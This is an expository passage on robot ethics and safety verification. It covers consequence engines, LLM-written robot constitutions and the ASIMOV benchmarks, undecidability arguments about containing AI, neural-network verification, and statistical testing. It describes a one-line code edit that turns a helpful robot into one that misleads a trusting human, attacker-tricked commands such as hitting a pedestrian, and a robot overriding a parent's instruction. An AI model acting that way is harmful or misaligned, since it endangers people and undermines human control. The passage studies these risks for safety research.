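Dennis and colleagues wanted firmer evidence than trial runs, so they rewrote the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could examine. A model checker is a program that works through every possible run of another program and reports whether a stated property holds in all of them. Model checking requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

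The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because people sometimes did. It did confirm that a person never fell in when the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. A second tool calculated that the first person never fell in, while the second fell in with a probability of about 72%.

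The robot's opening move caused this. Before anyone was in danger, it went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second person. The engine followed its rule throughout, but it evaluated only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless-looking move would leave it with no good options later. A kitchen robot that carries the plates to the sink while the child is still across the room could make the same mistake.

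Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine on its own, with four unnamed actions and every possible combination of four outcomes for each, a total of 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole unless it predicts that every other action will too. The proof covers how the engine chooses among actions, but not whether its predictions are accurate. If the simulation assumes that a toddler walks at half the true speed, the toddler can reach the knife even though the proof holds. The engine also rates a given outcome as equally bad in every context, and its designers set its priorities.

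### One changed line

A robot that chooses actions by predicting and scoring their outcomes will pursue whatever scores highest. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots shared an arena with two floor positions that served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot played the human and didn't know which was which. The other knew, and about once a second it compared five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and how good the result would be for each of them.

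The three experiments differed in a single line of code, which determined whose result counted:

| Robot | What it maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's result | Pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own result | Walked to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | The human's result with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

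The aggressive robot exploited the human's trust in its advice, though it gained nothing by doing so. The ethical version had needed that same trust to help.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. This is true of the parts that model people, since a robot has to predict what would hurt someone whether it is meant to prevent the harm or cause it. The conclusion is less striking for the other parts, because a robot that can carry a mug around a moving child already predicts where people will go, with or without an ethical code. The more useful lesson is that, in this design, anyone who can edit one line controls the robot's ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot verify its rules with a secure server and shutting down any robot that fails, but they doubt that this would deter a determined designer or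 hacker. They put their hopes in legislation instead.

### Rules in ordinary language

Language models removed the obstacle that roboticists had named in 2009, because a maker can now include a robot constitution, a set of rules in plain English, in the model's instructions. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models generate their constitutions in four stages instead of writing them by hand.

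The first stage produces rules from pictures, starting with an ordinary photograph from a camera on a robot or on a person doing chores. A model that handles both images and text suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it to the photograph. The first model then writes several situations based on the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and rules that would exclude the bad instructions. One picture with an added chainsaw led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at anything alive. The team applied the same approach to US hospital reports of 338,265 injuries from 2023, but the robot constitutions they tested used only rules from pictures.

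In the second stage, a model goes through the long list of rules and includes each one in the constitution only if it adds something new and doesn't conflict with the rules already there. In the third stage, a model amends the constitution by generating a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewriting the rule to handle it, and repeating the process. For instance, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

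In the last stage, a model checks whether an instruction violates the constitution. It receives the constitution, a picture, a description of the situation and the instruction, then outputs true or false, names the rule and suggests a safer instruction. In a live demonstration over a video call, the model allowed cutting a banana with a knife but flagged a violation when a hand lay on the board instead. On another occasion it flagged cutting the banana, giving the reason that the banana was a fragile item.

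Written rules make a robot easier to control because people can read them. A parent or a regulator can find a sentence about knives and change it, which they can't do with billions of model weights. Sermanet and colleagues expect users to edit the rules, because a rule that suits a hospital may be absurd in a home. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision.

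### What 84.3% measures

To compare constitutions, the team built ASIMOV, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. No robot moves during the test. "Alignment" is the share of answers that match the labels people gave, and random guessing would score about 50%.

The team ran each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answers. In adversary mode, the team instructs it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow the constitution strictly. Adversary mode shows how much the written rules contribute when the model's own judgement has gone wrong. The headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two modes.

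| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules after five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
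| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the constitution that scored best overall beats having no constitution by only 4.1 points, and part of that gap may come from how the question was worded. Without a constitution, the researchers had to ask whether the instruction was undesirable, which they acknowledge is a vaguer question. The 32 generated rules scored lower in normal mode than no rules until the team amended them. Amendment raised their average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of amendment made Asimov's laws worse.

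The large gains are in adversary mode, and they tend to grow with the length of the constitution. A short text such as "do no harm" relies on the model's judgement of what harm is, so it fails when that judgement is wrong. A long, specific text leaves less to the model's judgement, so whoever wrote or approved it keeps more control. But the best-performing constitution is about as long as a short novel. Few parents would read it, and a robot that has to process it before each decision reacts more slowly.

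The evidence also rests on few human judgements. Sermanet and colleagues generated about 2.9 million instructions but collected human labels for 1,140, of which 35 concerned the automatically generated dilemmas. If every label counts equally, a score of around 85% in one mode has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the ranking of the top few constitutions is unreliable. The labels also reflect the views of the people who gave them, and the team notes that people in other places and cultures might want different answers.

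In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers took seven commands that attackers had tricked a self-driving system into producing, such as hitting a pedestrian, and passed them to a separate model to check. The checker caught all seven with some constitutions. It also did so without a constitution when the researchers told it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real, so the separate check seems to have mattered at least as much as the rules.

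### From judging instructions to running a robot

A model can recognise a dangerous instruction in text and still miss the same danger through a camera. The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tests these skills separately. It has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum load. Five people labelled each scenario and video, and the team discarded cases on which the labellers disagreed too much.

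In September 2025, the leading models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions. In 74% of cases, the best model correctly judged whether an action would raise or lower the risk. On video, accuracy at recognising the risk fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, but its estimate of the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury was within half a second of the human answer in only 56% of videos.

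The picture test was the hardest. The researchers stated a limit, for example that the robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked the model to point to objects it could safely handle. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The limit was in the instructions, as a constitution would be, so this is direct evidence that a model can be given a rule in words and fail to apply it to what the camera shows. Smaller, faster models, which a maker would want to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower. Models did better when they were given more time to reason, and when they were trained on worked examples of such reasoning.

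These models are now more than a year old, and Google has since moved on to testing models that control a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced one such test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the robot's tools, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks for human help when it is unsure. This is a better test for the kitchen than the earlier ones because a good response there may be to stop and fetch the parent.

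Hansen and Xu report that their reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it once the area was clear. That is the right behaviour in a factory, but in the kitchen, where the child may stay at the table all evening, a robot that stops whenever a person is near might never clear the table.

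Despite these results, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read strictly, that excludes a kitchen where there is a bread knife and a toddler. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly describes an earlier feature that stopped the robot for people as research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

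In an outside test from October 2026, *Inspect Robots* connected six general-purpose models to a pair of robot arms and gave them four unsafe instructions, including one to mutilate a human-shaped object. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials. That is encouraging for models with no special robot constitution, but a parent would want them to refuse more reliably.

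### The knife and the child

Two sensible rules can conflict within seconds. Suppose the constitution includes the rules "never move a sharp object within a metre of a child" and "never leave a sharp object within a child's reach". The robot is collecting plates when the child walks up and stretches towards the bread knife. Lifting the knife would break the first rule, and leaving it would break the second. An ethical governor that enforced both would stop the robot from lifting the knife but could not stop the child from reaching for it.

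A consequence engine would compare harms instead. Winfield's version gives each action one predicted outcome, but a maker could extend it to weigh outcomes by their chances. Say that a cut counts 10 and a bump 4, and that the simulation produces these (invented) chances:

| Action | Chance of a cut | Chance of a bump | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep still | 30% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Call the parent and wait | 20% | 0% | 2.0 |
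| Block the child's hand with the empty arm | 5% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Lift the knife away | 10% | 0% | 1.0 |

The robot lifts the knife. But if the simulation has underestimated the child's speed and the true chance of a cut during the lift is 35%, the expected harm is 3.5, and lifting the knife is the worst option. The cruder first rule would have stopped the robot from lifting it. A maker should let the robot weigh harms only if they trust the simulation. Otherwise they should prefer the cruder rule, even though it will sometimes leave a knife where a child can get it.

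Amending a rule to resolve a conflict can leave the robot to make the difficult judgment. For example, if the rule becomes "never move a sharp object near a child, unless leaving it there is more dangerous", the robot has to compare the two dangers itself. Each exception of this kind makes the rule more sensible but gives the maker less control over what the robot will do. Some moral choices may also be undecidable, in which case no set of amendments would produce a procedure that is right every time.

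The parent may also say "leave the knife, I've got it". If safety outranks obedience, as in the 2017 experiments, a robot that predicts a cut will ignore the instruction, and its gripper may reach the knife at the same time as the parent's hand. A better rule would have the robot give way to an adult within reach. But someone has to think of that rule first, and an internal ethical code was supposed to mean that the maker didn't have to foresee such cases.

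### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Philosophers call a machine with built-in moral reasoning an artificial moral agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) explains a scale by the philosopher James Moor that helps classify the robots described so far. An implicit ethical agent, such as an arm that cannot move fast, is safe because of its design and has no moral content in its software. An explicit ethical agent, such as Winfield's robot, uses moral premises to make decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and so far only humans qualify.

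The case for building explicit agents starts from the computer scientist Rosalind Picard's remark that "the greater the freedom of a machine, the more it will need moral standards". A robot working unsupervised among people makes choices that affect them, whether or not anyone has given it standards. Some researchers would rather keep machines from acting on their own wherever people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, and that it gives up benefits such as the lives and injuries self-driving cars could spare by preventing accidents. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* reports that Wendell Wallach goes further and calls artificial moral agents necessary and inevitable.

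In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) put the burden of proof on those who build such machines. They examine five reasons machine ethicists give for building them: the machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason about morals better than people do, and teach people about human morality. They find that nobody has justified these reasons well enough for commercial development to go ahead.

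The experiments bear on several of the five reasons for building ethics into robots. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, one edit turned a helper into a saboteur, which weakens the hope of preventing immoral use, though a robot that refuses a cruel order from an ordinary user still prevents some. It is hard to show with benchmarks like ASIMOV that a robot reasons about morality better than people do, because a perfect score means agreeing with people. Learning about human morality is a good reason for laboratory work such as Winfield's, but not for selling the robots.

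Preventing harm is the strongest of the five reasons. Sceptics answer that ordinary precautions do it better, and keeping a knife on a high shelf does protect a child more reliably than any robot constitution tested so far. But precautions cover only the hazards that somebody thought of. A robot that meets an unforeseen hazard will do something, even if it only stands still, and the maker has to decide whether to give it some basis for choosing. That supports adding a modest internal code to ordinary precautions, but not replacing them with it.

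Other critics deny that a machine can be a moral agent, rejecting the functionalist view that anything that reliably acts like a moral agent is one. *Moral zombies* argues, among other things, that engineers may never build an algorithm that fully matches human moral behaviour. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that matching this behaviour would not be enough, because virtue requires acting for the right reasons, which a machine without experience cannot do.

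To control the robot, the parent doesn't need to decide whether it is a moral agent. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes the philosopher Anthony Beavers's distinction between an agent that does the right thing, "however determined", and one that is also responsible for it. The parent needs the first kind. Vanderelst and Winfield hold that robots are tools and that people must always be responsible for them. A maker who advertised the robot as a moral agent might be tempted to blame the robot's judgement after an accident, even though the maker had chosen the rules, the scores and the threshold at which the robot stopped obeying the parent.

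## Proving and testing behaviour before deployment

Before a robot enters a kitchen, its maker will want to know how it will use any judgement left to it. A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, not just the ones somebody has tested. Dennis and colleagues could prove results about the consequence engine because they had reduced it to 65,536 cases. A whole robot faces far more, and several authors have used results from mathematical logic to argue that nobody can prove such a machine safe.

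### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, and others run for ever, usually because they are stuck in a loop. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no single program can do this correctly for every program and input.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has written the checker. They could then use it to build a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary first runs the checker to test whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the checker reports that it would, Contrary enters an endless loop. If the checker reports that it would run for ever, Contrary stops.

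Contrary can be given its own text as input. If Contrary then finishes, the checker must have wrongly reported that it would run for ever. If Contrary runs for ever, the checker either wrongly reported that it would finish or never gave an answer. The checker fails in every case, so it can't give the right answer for every program, as it was supposed to.

People can still tell whether many programs will finish. A program that only executes a fixed list of simple instructions, with no loops or jumps, always finishes. They can also run a program and wait, which gives the right answer if it finishes, but a program still running after a year may be stuck or just slow.

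Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If some programs behave a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, a program could run some other program, ignore the result, and then swing a robot's arm. The arm swings only if the other program finishes, so a method that could always predict the swing would also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length, but safety depends on what the robot does.

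### The engineer and the railway switch

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned this mathematics into a moral problem for a robot. They began with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In their first version, every option is bad. In the next two, a villain is about to throw a switch that would send the trolley towards some workers, but she may change her mind, or the switch may have rusted solid without anyone knowing. People would do no better than robots in these cases, because the right choice either doesn't exist or depends on facts nobody has.

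Their fourth version removes those difficulties. The villain, an engineer who now claims to have reformed, has written the software for a new railway switch. She delivers it in person with all its code, and a robot must decide whether to release her. She should stay in custody if the software would ever send a train onto a track closed for repairs, and go free otherwise. The code determines the right choice, and nothing is hidden or random, but no algorithm can choose correctly for every program she might have written.

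It seems that the engineer could help by promising that her software always finishes quickly, since that rules out endless loops. Englert and colleagues' Proposition 10 shows that the promise doesn't help. Suppose the software finishes within *c* · *n* + *c* steps whenever it receives *n* input signals, where *c* is a fixed number. There is still no algorithm that can always tell whether some input would make it reach a particular instruction, such as the one that throws the switch. The proof turns any halting question into a question about switch software:

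1. Take any program B and any input for it. The question is whether B finishes.
2. Write switch software that counts the signals it receives and then runs B for that many steps.
3. If B finishes within those steps, the software throws the switch towards the workers. If not, it leaves the switch alone and stops.

This software always stops soon after the signals end. If B finishes after nine million steps, a sequence of nine million signals will throw the switch, and if B never finishes, no sequence will. An inspector who could always tell whether the software was dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem. Every run ends, but there is no limit to how many inputs the inspector would have to consider.

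Englert and colleagues point out that the result also applies when someone inspects the robot's program. In the kitchen, a subcontractor might supply an update that works well until the robot has received a certain long series of commands. Simpler triggers exist, such as the particular date that activated the Michelangelo computer virus.

Their theorem is discouraging, but they recommend a practical safeguard. Whoever approves a machine should demand a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The engineer has to find the proof, and the robot can refuse any software that arrives without one. A robot that does this will reject some harmless programs, but it will not install a program that breaks the specification.

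### Harm, containment and the order to disobey

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same reasoning to harm. They imagined a program that runs an arbitrary program and then harms people. It does harm only if the arbitrary program finishes. No algorithm can decide that for every program and input, so none can always decide whether people will come to harm. They concluded that containment is also impossible, because a perfect guard would have to block a program if it was going to do harm and allow it otherwise.

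Their conclusion holds only if the guard must let every harmless program run. A guard that may block harmless programs is easy to build, because cutting power to the arm stops every dangerous swing along with every useful one. A maker can accept a guard that blocks some harmless programs as long as the robot still clears enough tables.

Alfonseca and colleagues wrote about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds. They assumed that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They acknowledged that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling programs, but thought such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. Restrictions would limit the usefulness of a robot that only has to clear a table much less.

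One of their examples now supports the opposing view. They described a family of tiny programs with five internal states, including about 40 that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, established with a computer-checked proof which programs in that family eventually stop. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved the cases they cared about through persistent work.

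The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader claim. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and describes four kinds of control using a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
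| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Receives no request, but stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

Yampolskiy argues that each step down the list takes some control away from the passenger. This is a real trade-off, like the kitchen robot's choice when the parent says "leave the knife". But he also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" can't carry out the order, because obeying it means disobeying and disobeying it means obeying.

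Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" argument proves less than he needs. On Dennett's definition, controlling a thing means being able to drive it into whichever of its normal states one wants, and "Disobey!" doesn't name a state. A parent whose robot fails to follow that order has lost nothing useful. Yampolskiy also chose to study the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover the easier ones. He is right about that, but failure in the hardest case doesn't imply failure in the easier ones. He accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". The kitchen robot lies somewhere between that program and a self-improving superintelligence.

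A timer guarantees that a robot will always finish deliberating. If the robot hasn't reached a decision after half a second, it can stand still, though that choice may be wrong. Passamonti (2024) therefore reads too much into the halting problem in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, which argues that a machine cannot be a moral agent because nobody can provide such a guarantee.

### Choosing a design that allows proof

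These theorems are about methods that must work for every program, but a maker needs to check only the one program it chose.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard, but argue that makers should build AIs from parts and operations already proved to preserve it. An ordinary neural network is a good starting point. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. If the input has *L* bits, somebody could in principle check all 2^*L* possible inputs.

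In practice, nobody could check every possible input. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million bits, and the number of possible photographs has more than 360,000 digits. Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem in its strict form never applies to them, but a computer with only one megabit of memory still has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a manageable number. Checking this many cases is possible in principle but would take far too long, so a maker still has to find a proof that avoids going through them one by one.

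If a robot runs its network in a loop and stops only when the network outputs "finished", there may also be no guarantee that it ever stops. Melo and colleagues would force it into a final state after a set number of steps, and would limit the final states to about 32 so that specialists could study each one. The kitchen robot, for example, might put down whatever it is holding and stand still after 20 minutes.

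The limit has to be a fixed number. Englert and colleagues' switch software always stopped, but its behaviour was still undecidable because it could run longer when it received more signals. A robot that must stop after 20 minutes can take in only 20 minutes' worth of camera images, so the number of possible jobs is finite. If it carries its memory from one job to the next, however, a proof about a single evening has to cover every memory it could have built up by then. A maker can restore the limit by capping or wiping the memory, but the robot then forgets things it has learned, such as where the cups go.

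Even then, Melo and colleagues claim only that the question has become answerable. The answer may still be that the robot is unsafe.

### The argument against finite machines

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues that no general method can certify that a machine is safe in every possible combination of hardware and surroundings. It relies on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita treats each combination of hardware and surroundings as one such structure. Each may be finite, but there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all be checked one by one.

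The undecidability result is correct, but a robot maker can avoid the problem by limiting the conditions the robot is meant for. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable in one fixed finite structure, though the computation is infeasible in the worst case. A maker who states the largest room, the greatest number of objects and the longest job the robot is meant for again has a finite list of cases. A parent who needs a robot that is safe in kitchens gains nothing from extending the guarantee to kitchens of unlimited size.

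The second half of the paper is more troubling for robots that learn at home. It is about whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita shows that Rice's theorem also applies to this question for a broad class of such changes. He concludes that an automatic guarantee can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes.

A robot with fixed weights, a limited memory and occasional updates from its maker comes close to meeting that condition. The maker can examine each update before sending it out, so it doesn't need to predict the effect of every possible update. If the robot retrains itself overnight, it has to stay switched off until somebody has checked the result, or it will run on a policy that nobody has examined. Gumbau Mezquita calls the time between retraining and checking the uncertified window.

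Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by another AI doesn't help, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI would itself be too general to verify. The advice from Englert and colleagues partly avoids this problem, since a program that checks finished proofs can be short and fixed no matter how clever the machine that found them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a later critique of alignment research, is more guarded than Gumbau Mezquita and allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. A robot maker therefore needs to know how restricted those conditions have to be.

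### What verifiers can do with a neural network

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, usually carried out by software, to show that a system meets a precise specification. For a neural network *N*, the specification describes a range of inputs, *P*, and a set of forbidden outputs, *Q*. The verifier then looks for a counterexample:

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \land Q(N(x))$$

A verifier checks whether any input in a given range leads the network to a forbidden output. If it proves that none does, the network is safe over the whole range, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody tested.

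Most leading verifiers work by calculating bounds. Suppose a toy network sets the speed of an arm, in metres per second, from the distance *d* to the nearest object, in metres:

$$v = \max(0,\, d-0.1) + \max(0,\, 0.3-d)$$

The specification is that *v* must stay below 0.5 whenever *d* is between 0 and 0.4. Over that range, each of the two terms can be as large as 0.3, so the verifier's first bound on the speed is 0.6, which is too high to prove the specification. This bound adds the two maximums, although the terms never reach them at the same value of *d*. The verifier therefore splits the range in half. For *d* between 0 and 0.2, the first term is at most 0.1 and the second at most 0.3, so the speed is at most 0.4. For *d* between 0.2 and 0.4, the limits on the two terms are swapped, and the speed is again at most 0.4. Both bounds are below 0.5, which proves the specification for the whole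 range.

This toy network has one input and needed one split. With 11 inputs, halving each range once produces 2,048 boxes, and a camera supplies many thousands of inputs. Verifiers use tighter bounds and more selective splitting, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

An annual competition tracks the progress of neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and a set of problems with networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier can sometimes handle a big network if the range of inputs is narrow enough. Two of the networks were vision transformers, which resemble the image-processing part of many VLAs. That benchmark's organisers had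 to shrink them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The task for these two was to prove that the network's answer would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of the full brightness range.

The π0.7 model from Physical Intelligence has about 4.9 billion weights, 35 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Writing the specification is an even bigger obstacle than size. A condition such as "no pixel changes by more than 1/255" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for the set of all camera images that contain a child.

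Better tools may come quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write a verifier over two months, and it took second place in the competition. But faster programming doesn't remove the explosive growth, and a verifier that gives a wrong answer is worse than one that gives none. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

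### Proving a small part of a large robot

Because no verifier can handle a whole VLA, some researchers put the safety-critical decision in a part small enough to verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a wheeled robot's policy in two. A large model processes the images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives 11 distance readings from a laser scanner, and it alone chooses whether the robot turns left, turns right or moves forward.

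The researchers required the small network to avoid obstacles whatever numbers the large model sent it, so the proof holds even if the large model mistakes a child for a chair. In simulated indoor navigation, the verifier certified 78.9% of the small network's possible inputs for one version of the large model and 91.2% for another, which was built on a VLA. These certificates are statistical. The verifier was set to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was wrongly certified. For inputs outside that region, the robot relied on a separate check while it was running.

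The method works for hazards that a simple sensor can measure. A laser scanner near the floor would detect the child's legs but not the hand reaching for the knife. Corsi and colleagues say the method does not cover rules that depend on understanding an image, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table. Their test robot had only three possible actions, while the kitchen robot has two arms with seven joints each.

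### From the network to the room

A proof about a network on its own doesn't account for feedback. The robot's movement changes what its sensors pick up, and the new readings go back into the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, argues that checking a network in isolation cannot establish that the whole loop stays safe over time. For example, a proof that a robot arm never exceeds its speed limit doesn't rule out the arm moving slowly into someone's face.

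To prove something about the loop, engineers combine the network with equations for the robot's motion and calculate every position the robot could reach. The calculation must round outwards at each step to avoid leaving any out, and with large networks the region soon becomes too big to be informative. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this limits the approach to controllers with hundreds of neurons, while modern motion planners have millions. It proposes letting the large planner suggest a path and verifying only a small controller that keeps the robot close to that path. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, instead train the controller together with the mathematical evidence for its stability, which makes the finished network easier to certify.

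Another technique gives guarantees that hold indefinitely. Engineers first prove that any controller will keep the machine safe if it follows certain rules, such as braking whenever an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. They then need to verify only that the network follows those rules. *Vancomycert* describes earlier work that did this for aircraft collision avoidance.

All of these proofs are about equations, which may not match the real robot or its surroundings. In one problem from the 2026 competition, the verifier has to show that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The problem represents the drone with a neural network trained to approximate how a real drone moves in two dimensions. In another problem, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Because nobody can specify all possible camera images, a second network generates them from four numbers, and the proof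 covers only the images that network can produce. If rain makes the real runway look different from those images, the proof no longer applies to the aircraft.

The arithmetic can differ as well. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so a result very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for such cases.

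In the kitchen, most of the doubt would lie in the assumptions about people and objects. A proof might assume that the mug weighs less than a kilogram, the floor is dry, the cameras point where they did in the factory and the child moves no faster than two metres a second. Any of these can be false on a given evening. But a proof's assumptions are written down, so an engineer can inspect each one or fit a sensor that stops the robot when one fails.

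### How much a clean test record shows

Testing relies on fewer assumptions about how the robot works than proof does, because it uses the real machine. However, rare failures take a very long time to appear in tests.

Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* on each job, independently of the other jobs. The chance that it completes *n* jobs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

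$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes n test jobs without a failure, its maker can say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than about 3/n of jobs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 jobs without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

Corsi and colleagues also tried their system on a real robot. It collided in 27.8% of runs with the run-time check off and in none of 18 runs with it on. The check clearly helped, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of about 15%.

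The same rule works for hours of operation, with the failure rate per hour at most 3 divided by the number of clean hours. To support a claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a maker needs 3 million hours without any. The table shows what 100 robots running day and night could achieve:

| Test period | Clean hours | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72,000 | Less than 1 in 24,000 hours |
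| 1 year | 876,000 | Less than 1 in 292,000 hours |
| 1,250 days | 3,000,000 | Less than 1 in 1 million hours |
| 34 years | 30,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10 million hours |

A single dangerous failure during testing would raise the required testing time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. One failure in a million hours is not an especially strict target. If a million households each used a robot that failed at that rate for an hour a day, there would be one dangerous failure a day on average.

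The calculation assumes that the test hours resemble real use, which is hard to arrange. A hundred robots with the same weights share the same flaws. If no test home has a toddler, testers won't learn how the robots behave around toddlers, even after 3 million hours. Fei and colleagues' tests with moved cameras showed that good results in one set of conditions may not carry over to another.

Makers can save time by staging dangerous situations. Suppose they have a child-sized dummy beside the table reach for the knife 3,000 times, and the robot responds safely every time. That supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 such encounters. If a real home has one encounter per 100 hours, the failure rate for this hazard is below 1 in 100,000 hours. Waiting for 3,000 encounters in a real home would take 300,000 hours. The method depends on knowing how often children reach for knives, on the dummy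 behaving like a child, and on someone having thought of the hazard.

Testing in simulation is cheaper still, since a computer can model thousands of kitchens at once, but the results mostly show how the robot behaves in the simulator. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), an Australian review of robot safety, warns of the gap between simulators and the real world and notes that the more faithful simulators are expensive to run.

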